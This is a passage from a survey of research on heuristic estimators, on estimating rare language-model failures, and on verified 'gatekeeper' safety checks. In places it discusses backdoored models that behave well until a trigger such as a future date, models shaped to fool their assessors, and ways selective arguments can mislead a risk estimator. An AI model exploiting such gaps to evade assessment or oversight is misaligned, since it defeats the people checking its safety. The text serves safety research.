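Simple estimators break these rules. Suppose an estimator takes the best proven lower and upper limits on a quantity and outputs the midpoint. Let *A* and *B* be two bits about which nobody can prove anything. The estimator gives each of their four possible combinations a probability of one half. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is correct.

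Another simple estimator treats every step of a calculation as independent. On one small circuit with three input bits, it gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, while the true chance is 25%, because two parts of the circuit share an input. The best attempt in the 2022 paper tracks the correlations specified in an argument, but it can output impossible values, such as a negative average for the square of a real number. Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties are also informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think".

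The 2024 paper adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version is iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′).

The inner estimate uses all of Π, and the outer one predicts it using only Π′. The rule requires this prediction to equal the current estimate. In the digit example, the estimate after the first proof is 90.5, so the best prediction of the estimate after the second proof is also 90.5. If the best prediction were 92, the estimator should already have moved its estimate to 92.

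The other version is error orthogonality. For any quantities *X* and *Y*, and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G((*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) · G(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of *Y*, and the second is an estimate of another quantity, *X*, made from no more information. The rule requires the two to appear uncorrelated to anyone who has the arguments in Π₂. If they were correlated, the estimate of *X* would help correct the estimate of *Y*.

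Suppose an estimator receives the proof of the first digit and uses it when asked for that digit, but ignores it when asked for the sum, so its estimate of the sum stays at 90. This estimator can satisfy iterated estimation, because an estimate that never changes is easy to predict. It fails error orthogonality, because its estimate of the sum tends to be too low when the first digit is high. Before anyone sees the proof, the expected product of the error and the digit is 8.25, not zero.

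These rules are less useful for finding a good estimator than they appear. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out that a program could detect questions about its own estimates and return whatever answer the rule requires, without reasoning any better about anything else. The rules also describe how the estimator handles its own code, so they are hard to apply before that code exists.

They therefore tried a version, related to multicalibration, that anyone can check from outside. It requires errors to average to zero over a specified collection of problems and to be uncorrelated with specified predictors. For one class of problems, estimating the expected product of correlated normal variables, they proved that computing an accurate estimator with a simple linear form is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle, which nobody knows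 how to do efficiently.

They also studied the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. An estimator fitted by regression met the accuracy condition, but it sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided this but failed the accuracy condition. They concluded that the outside check was unlikely to succeed, and left open how to formalise the principle.

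### Dividing by *m* or by 2³⁰

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use such estimators to find out how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) calls an estimator mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of the word.

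The post illustrates the idea with the Liouville function λ(*n*), which is +1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 otherwise. The task is to estimate its average over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose someone picks *m* = 10,000 of these numbers at random and finds 4,950 values of +1 and 5,050 of −1, which sum to −100.

The sampling estimate divides the total by *m* and gives −0.01. It assumes that the other billion numbers are like the 10,000 in the sample. The mechanistic estimate presumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so it starts at zero and each calculated value changes only its own term in the sum. It divides the total by 2³⁰ and gives about −0.0000001.

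If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero. The sampling estimate typically has an error of about 0.01, so the mechanistic estimate is roughly 300 times more accurate. Almost all of this accuracy comes from the presumptions, not the 10,000 calculations. If λ were −1 for 60% of numbers, the true average would be −0.2. Sampling would reveal this at once, but the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until someone supplied an argument for the bias.

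Mathematicians now know a good deal about both presumptions for the Liouville function. The average of λ tends to zero, which is equivalent to the prime number theorem, as Wang and Yi (2026) note in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture*. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large the sum can be. *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture* (Lichtman, 2026) gives the limit for a close relative of λ, whose sum up to *N* is at most a constant times *N*^(1/2 + ε) for every ε above zero. The sum of *N* coin flips is typically about *N*^(1/2) in size. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The community around the proof checker Lean has full confidence in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). So for large *N*, zero is nearly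 as good an estimate of the sum as it would be if the values of λ were independent.

Winer says independence is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. But the hypothesis concerns the size of the sum, which can be small even when the values depend strongly on each other. For example, the running total of +1, −1, +1, −1 never exceeds 1, yet each value determines the next.

Taken literally, the independence claim is false. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2*n*) is always −λ(*n*). An estimator given this argument would treat the terms for *n* and 2*n* as canceling. The serious version of the claim is Chowla's conjecture, under which values a fixed distance apart, such as λ(*n*) and λ(*n* + 1), are uncorrelated in the long run, as are groups of three or more.

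In April 2026, *Improved bounds for the Fourier uniformity conjecture* described Chowla's conjecture as wide open even for pairs. OpenAI has since proved it for pairs, and Lichtman has strengthened the result, but it remains open for three or more values. Lichtman's upper bound on the average correlation between neighbours shrinks almost as fast as 1/ln *N*. When *N* is 2³⁰, 1/ln *N* is about 1 in 20, whereas coin flips would give a correlation of about 3 in 100,000. So mathematicians have proved only a small part of the independence that the mechanistic estimate relies on, though the estimate has turned out to be accurate.

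### Does every surprising pattern have a reason?

Winer accepts that heuristic assumptions can fail, and argues that when they do, someone could give a better argument that explains the failure and corrects the estimate. This applies the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers stated in 2023. According to the principle, anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason.

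For example, Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, though the simplest heuristic argument predicts a tie. The explanation, which took many decades to emerge, starts from a heuristic argument that primes and powers of primes, suitably weighted, split evenly between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must lean towards 3 to balance the squares.

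Christiano, Neyman and Xu believe that mathematicians have found adequate explanations of this kind for a significant majority of well-studied patterns, although many of the same patterns have no proof. This is their judgement, and they have no formal definition of an explanation to test it with. They also doubt that anyone could prove the principle for an interesting estimator, because that would mean ruling out every grand coincidence. The best candidate they know of for a counterexample is the consistency of strong systems of axioms, since it is unclear whether there is any heuristic reason to expect such systems to be free of contradictions.

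ARC's plan for AI depends on the principle. Suppose a neural network behaves very differently from what an estimator predicts for a typical network of its design. If the principle holds, something in the network's structure explains the difference, and an assessor could in theory add that explanation to the estimator's list of arguments. If the principle is false, a network could be dangerous for no reason that any argument would reveal, and the estimated risk could stay low however many arguments the assessor added.

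Even if an explanation exists, it may be useless or impossible to find. Checking every possible input to a program proves what the program does, but it takes far too long and leaves any pattern in the outputs as surprising as before. Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore suggest judging an explanation by how probable it makes the pattern, minus a penalty for its length.

Cryptography raises a further difficulty, because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer concedes that analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled in this way would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by recording structure as training creates it, but Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

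### Learning which predictions to trust

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a different account of reasoning with limited computation. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and updates these probabilities as new proofs arrive. The probabilities work like market prices. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited amount.

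This condition implies that if no efficient program can predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible value of such a digit a probability of about 10% long before it can calculate the digit. Its probabilities are also calibrated in the long run, provided that the share of true statements at each probability converges. Christiano, Neyman and Xu do not require a heuristic estimator to be calibrated. But the guarantees of logical induction hold only in the limit.

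A logical inductor also learns differently, in effect giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. Christiano, Neyman and Xu note that the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would not make it confident in the conjecture until it had seen that arguments of this type tend to make good predictions. This reliance on past performance is a weakness if the worry is an AI model that behaves well until some later occasion, because an assessor should then distrust the model's good record.

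The contrast is only partial, however. Christiano, Neyman and Xu compare themselves to a logical inductor, because part of the reason they want to formalise heuristic arguments is that such arguments have so often been right. Even if an estimator never generalises from a network's past behaviour, an assessor would still have to generalise from the method's past success.

### Valid arguments, chosen selectively

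A new argument can overturn a heuristic estimate but not a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu reply that a proof is often unavailable, because it has to rule out every possible connection, while an estimate has to include only those that people have found. Their example is a complicated function that outputs 0 or 1 with no apparent structure or bias. Almost certainly, more than 1% of its first *N* outputs are 1s for every *N* above 100. But if the function really has no structure, there is nothing to base a proof on, so the claim may be true but unprovable.

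A harder objection to answer is that someone can mislead a heuristic estimator using only true statements. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more. If an advocate submits proofs of only those nine, the estimate rises from 90 to 109.5, and if the advocate submits only the other eleven, it falls to 58.5. The correct answer is 78. A developer who wanted a low estimate of a model's risk could likewise submit only the arguments that lower the estimate.

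Iterated estimation does not prevent this, because it applies to arguments chosen before anyone knows what they will show. No rule could ensure that every valid argument improves the estimate, either. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the estimate of their sum is 0. If the first is +1 and the others are −1, proving that the first is +1 moves the estimate to 1, further from the true sum of −1. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them.

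Selective evidence can distort a sampling estimate even more. Someone who mistook the nine high digits for a random sample would estimate the sum at 133, because they would also use those digits to estimate the ones they hadn't seen. In a mechanistic estimate, each digit changes only its own term.

One remedy is to let a critic submit arguments too. The estimator has to consider all the arguments, whatever their order, so a critic who supplies the eleven missing proofs brings the estimate to exactly 78. This works because there are only twenty digits. For harder questions the exchange may never end, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu discuss cases in which selective arguments prevent an estimator from reaching a reasonable answer in any finite time.

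Another remedy is to fix in advance which calculations to do, or to choose them at random, so that the advocate can't pick them. Winer allows random choice in a mechanistic estimate, as long as nobody assumes that the unexamined parts resemble the examined ones. An estimate based on nine randomly chosen digits can still be wrong, but not because someone picked the digits to get a particular result. Neither method helps with arguments that people have to discover, such as the one that overturned the estimate for Fermat's equation with cubes.

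For really convincing heuristic arguments, Christiano, Neyman and Xu set a stronger requirement, that it should be possible to write a formal version that keeps the estimate close to its value whatever misleading arguments an opponent adds. This seems reasonable for twin primes, because any large revision to the expected number of them would be a major discovery in number theory. Their challenge is to find an estimator that meets this standard on many examples it was not designed for. In 2022, they believed that every existing fully precise estimator would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

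## How well can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

The Alignment Research Center hopes that heuristic estimators will one day measure risks too small for testing to reveal. Researchers call this problem low-probability estimation. The assessor has a model, a precisely specified distribution of inputs and a test for some bad behaviour, and wants to know the probability that a random input leads to that behaviour. If this probability is far below 1/*n*, a sample of *n* inputs will almost always contain no failures, whether the true figure is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion billion.

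Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to care about failures too rare to sample. A model may receive far more inputs in use than in training, and inputs that were very rare in training may become common, for example because attackers send them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, adds the case of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for such models by using an input distribution wide enough to give every input the model could meet some probability, however small. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that no model could meet it by accident.

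### Searching for triggers and extrapolating from activations

In importance sampling, the assessor draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the new one. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains two particular words, and each word appears in 1 in 10,000 prompts, independently of the other. The failure rate is then 1 in 100 million. If the assessor instead samples prompts in which each word appears half the time, still independently, a quarter of them cause a failure, and each failure counts as 4 in 100 million. The average over all the sampled prompts is 1 in 100 million, which matches the original failure rate.

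This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. But the assessor has to find a distribution that makes failures common, which is about as hard as finding the triggers. If the search finds no triggers, the estimate is zero. If there are two triggers and the search finds only one, the estimate will usually be too low.

Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of search on models that give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and output the token with the highest score. The token-by-token search makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the target token's logit, but it can't represent combinations, such as a target that appears only when the last two input tokens match. The random-walk search can represent combinations because it moves through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from a method for finding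 jailbreaks.

In activation extrapolation, the assessor fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and reads the failure probability off its tail. This doesn't require any input that triggers the failure. In the simplest version, the assessor runs many ordinary prompts and records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit. The assessor then fits a normal distribution to these gaps to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

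Quadratic logit decomposition records the activations just before the model computes its logits, and splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts yield about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the fraction of these that would make the model output the target.

Estimating a failure rate by recombining the parts relies on the presumption of independence, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose *a* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and *b* is always *a*². The two are uncorrelated. If the model fails only when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it never fails, but recombining the parts gives a failure rate of 22%. If it fails only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the estimate is still 22%, but the true rate is 33%.

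Extrapolation is most clearly appealing when searching for triggers is hopeless. Wu and Hilton consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but treating the output as random immediately gives a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for that code.

### The first benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input token independently from one of eight distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model output a particular ordinary token that it rarely produces. To find the true probabilities, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1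 in 100,000, and limited each method to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model.

Squared error, like the Brier score, barely penalises an estimate of zero for a rare event, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. With *r* for the true risk and *e* for the estimated risk, it is

*r*/*e* − ln(*r*/*e*) − 1.

The loss is a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. It is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row uses the best single constant as the estimate, as a stand-in for ordinary sampling.

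| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to logit gaps | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of extrapolation on average. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. None of the methods was very accurate. A loss of 1.48 equals the loss from overestimating every probability by a factor of 11, or underestimating every one by a factor of nearly 4. Performance also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk's loss was 0.55 for one distribution and 2.30 for another.

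Quadratic logit decomposition improved with many more samples, but it levelled off while still performing worse than importance sampling. This suggests that the method was limited by its independence assumption rather than by too little computation.

The table also overstates how accurate every method would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with the formula *ax*^*c* + *b*, choosing *a*, *b* and *c* to minimise the loss. They checked the fit on held-out tokens, but it still required the true probabilities of the other tokens, which an assessor with a real model would not have.

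### When it is better to guess too high

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the benchmark without this correction. Importance sampling often gave the rarest tokens an estimated probability of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimation to activations that remain dependent after the method removes their correlations.

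They propose a method based on multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. The score of a set of activations is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce, and draw a population from it.
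2. Set a threshold that only some of the population exceed, and record what fraction do.
3. Discard the rest, copy the survivors to replace them, and move the copies around at random. The moves follow the fitted distribution but never take a copy below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

If a tenth of the population survives at each level, nine levels are enough to reach a probability of 1 in a billion.

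To compare methods that sometimes output zero, Parulekar and Liu also designed a family of losses:

∫ (*t* − *r*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, taken from *r* to *e*.

The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and *α* sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When *α* is 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low by some factor about as much as one that is too high by the same factor. A larger *α* penalizes underestimates more heavily. The formula is the Itakura–Saito loss when *α* = 2 and *ε* = 0.

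The best method depended on the choice of *α*. When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that auditors checking for catastrophic risk may prefer the method that overestimates, while users who want to avoid false alarms may prefer splitting.

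However, estimates that tend to be too high are not upper bounds. The overestimation came from how activations happened to depend on each other in these models, and as the example with *a* and *b* shows, dependence can also make the estimate too low. An assessor would need a reason to expect overestimation in a different model before relying on it.

Splitting also relies on a fitted distribution that assumes the coordinates of the activations are independent once their correlations are removed. Some of its estimates were far too low, especially for hexadecimal inputs, and Parulekar and Liu attribute these to a poor fit in the distribution's tail. The sampler may also reach activations that no prompt could produce. The benchmark is least reliable for the rarest tokens, where these methods matter most, because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3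 billion samples.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Developers care more about harmful responses from large models than about single tokens from tiny ones. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting such responses. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the target behaviour when it answers that query. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to predict how the risk grows from a small evaluation to full deployment.

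Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 100 test queries is 1 in a million, among 1,000 it is 1 in 100,000, and among 10,000 it is 1 in 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of ten million queries will produce the behaviour 10% of the time. A developer who read only one response to each of the 10,000 test queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. The method uses more information than a count of failures, because a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm counts as a warning even if no harm occurs.

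The extrapolation has some theoretical support, because for a wide class of distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. But the developer has to assume that the test queries already show the pattern, and that users will send queries of the same kind. If one query in a million contains a trigger unlike anything in the other queries, a test set of 10,000 queries will probably not include it, and the extrapolation will not account for the failures it causes.

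The forecast also needs elicitation probabilities, which may be too small to measure by repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate them with importance sampling in *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell's group alters a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to fit the original. This takes far fewer samples than running the original model until it misbehaves. Parulekar and Liu suggest that splitting could also estimate elicitation probabilities, but they have tested it only on a different quantity, using random prompts with deterministic outputs.

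### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most successful method so far doesn't run the network on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random, untrained weights. These are simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs for a particular set of weights.

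The method describes the activations in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Those of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The user picks a maximum order *K*, and the calculation proceeds layer by layer:

1. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1 and all other cumulants equal to 0.
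2. Multiply by the layer's weights. This changes the cumulants by an exact formula. The new averages, for example, are weighted sums of the old ones.
3. Apply the activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The method approximates the function by a series of polynomials and uses it to calculate the new cumulants, dropping small terms.
4. Repeat for each layer. The averages at the output are the estimate.

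A network of three neurons shows where the error comes from. Two neurons receive independent standard normal inputs and apply ReLU, so each output has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The third neuron subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU to the difference, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.68. Treating the difference as normal gives an estimate of 0.33 for the third neuron's average output. The true average is 0.28, and the estimate is wrong because the difference is not normal. Including the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.31.

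In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related terms, so its input is much closer to a normal distribution and the approximation works better. Wu and colleagues found that the mean squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^*K*, where *n* is the width. The covariance between two different neurons is small in a wide network, so terms can be dropped from it while adding little error, but a neuron's own variance is larger and needs a more precise calculation. Without that calculation and one other correction, the error stopped shrinking with width.

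They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the method reaches a mean squared error of order *ε*² in time of order *n*/*ε*². Sampling takes time of order *n*²/*ε*², about *n* times as long. The result holds only when *n* is large and the target error *ε*² is of order 1/*n*² or smaller. It also describes an average over random weights, so the method could still be badly wrong about a particular network, as long as such networks are rare among random ones.

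The experiments used ReLU, which the theorem doesn't cover, and networks up to 256 neurons wide. Wu and colleagues compared the method with sampling at the same number of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. Their theory implies that a wider network would restore the advantage, but they don't know whether any such method can match sampling as depth grows without limit. The comparison leaves out running time, most of which currently goes on minor operations they haven't optimised.

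To study rare events, the researchers replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input is above 3. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The method's relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities 100 times below that threshold, or about 2 in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the threshold. Running 5,695 tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5 in 10,000.

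The bound from testing holds for any network, trained or not, as long as the tests are independent and representative. The much sharper estimate is not guaranteed for any single network. Its accuracy depends on the weights being typical of random ones, and training makes them atypical.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that something similar is possible for every network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this belief as the matching sampling principle. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the number of weights, such that the estimator, given the explanation:

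- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/*ε*² samples;
- has a squared error no larger than the expected squared error of those samples;
- is mechanistic rather than based on sampling.

As stated, the principle is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network and averages the error over them. A further version adds that finding the explanation should take no longer than training the network, up to a constant factor.

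ARC illustrates the intuition with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 49% of the time instead of the expected 50%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the discrepancy. If only the first ten bits affect the output, an estimator given an explanation that includes this fact can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. With time for only 512, it would check those and assume that the rest split evenly. This is only a little more accurate than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling in general, not that it can beat it.

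The larger gains should come from networks with more structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸, and ARC notes that a few million samples are enough for a rough estimate, whereas direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸. As with redundant software, the estimate depends on the assumption of independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

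The principle is a conjecture, and it is not fully precise because it relies on the word "mechanistic." By late 2025, ARC had a method that was competitive with sampling for estimating the size of a region bounded by random planes, and had extended it to some other random problems, such as estimating the permanent of a random matrix. These results concern typical random cases, whereas an AI model's weights come from a long search for ones that work.

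### Trained networks and real data

Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part. The estimator would need an account of the structured part, and ARC hopes to record this structure as training creates it. ARC is still practising on very small models. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC considers even these a challenge to explain fully. ARC and AIcrowd are also running a contest, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, for better estimates of random networks. AIcrowd calls trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

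Real inputs are a separate obstacle because nobody has a formula for what users will type. In his overview for ARC, Winer accepts that only measurement can show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. He argues that learning from samples is acceptable here because, although training may have shaped a model to fool its assessors, nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. In a simple case, the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown average. The assessor estimates the average from samples and then calculates the network's behaviour mechanistically, which is more accurate than running the network on the same samples. Winer's argument seems weaker for inputs written by attackers, who choose them to cause failures.

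David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, published a critique of the programme that May. One of his examples is a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts and the three are independent, they will occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. In real text they may well occur together more often, and analysing the model's weights would not necessarily reveal how often. ARC answered that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge of such patterns, but Matolcsi never managed to work out exactly what that means.

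Another of his objections would apply even to a perfect estimator. Christiano once imagined a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any input distribution that an assessor writes down beforehand gives those factors a negligible probability, so the correct estimate of the risk is also negligible. The true risk is far higher because the model's real inputs can differ from that distribution, and the model will misbehave on the day someone factors the number.

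Matolcsi also doubted that the estimates are feasible. He asked how anyone could calculate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending in a particular threat, when a story can reach that ending in so many ways. When he wrote, the main experimental result was that extrapolation performed worse than importance sampling. Cumulant propagation, a mechanistic method, has since outperformed sampling at estimating rare events, but only in untrained networks.

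Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, thinks its programme depends on two bets. He considers it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He concedes that nobody can yet predict from a frontier model's weights even how often it will solve simple, randomly generated mathematics problems. He still considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

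## Can a learned predictor of harm be the final check?

To estimate how often a model will cause harm, an assessor needs a description of the inputs the model will receive, and nobody has a complete one. A developer can partly avoid this problem by checking each output just before it takes effect, when the input is known. A second system, like the monitor for agents that use unreliable tools, blocks the output if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Some researchers want to train a predictor of this probability and prove something about its estimates.

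### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would rule out sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would check that the risk from each sequence is below a limit.

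Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Ordinary tests are near the bottom. Methods at levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever. At level 8, the user also knows how much the method has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

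Critics object that even a level 10 proof is only about the world model. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA sequences safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson is also extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI.

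*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the framework by arguing that a world model must be sound but need not be complete. A sound model might imply that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, researchers could show, without simulating a human body, that a virus won't infect people. They would check every protein the virus makes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one route to harm, since a toxin can injure people without any virus entering their cells.

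Dalrymple and colleagues add that a guarantee can account for doubt about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Because ε is an estimate, the guarantee about the real world is also an estimate, though the proof may be exact. They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rely on testing instead, but those assumptions can still be false.

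The reply to critics also concedes that the framework does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The framework does suit electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the framework since mid-2024. Its programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised models because frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 it had moved £18 million from that plan to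 tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

The programme ends in 2027, and its first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control. The specification for a firewall is much clearer than "causes no harm", so success with a firewall would be only weak evidence that the approach works in more open settings.

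### Why an average can understate harm

Nobody can write an accurate world model of something like an economy by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues consider learning such models from data. A Bayesian learner assigns a posterior probability to each of many theories of the world. The obvious way to estimate harm is then to average the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains why this average can be too low. One of the theories is right, but we don't know which, and if it has a low posterior probability, the others can outweigh its correct warning. Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a chemical plant. Theories with 95% of the posterior probability predict no harm, and one theory with the other 5% predicts that an explosion is certain. The average probability of harm is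 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 10% would allow the change, even though the true risk is 100% if that one theory is right.

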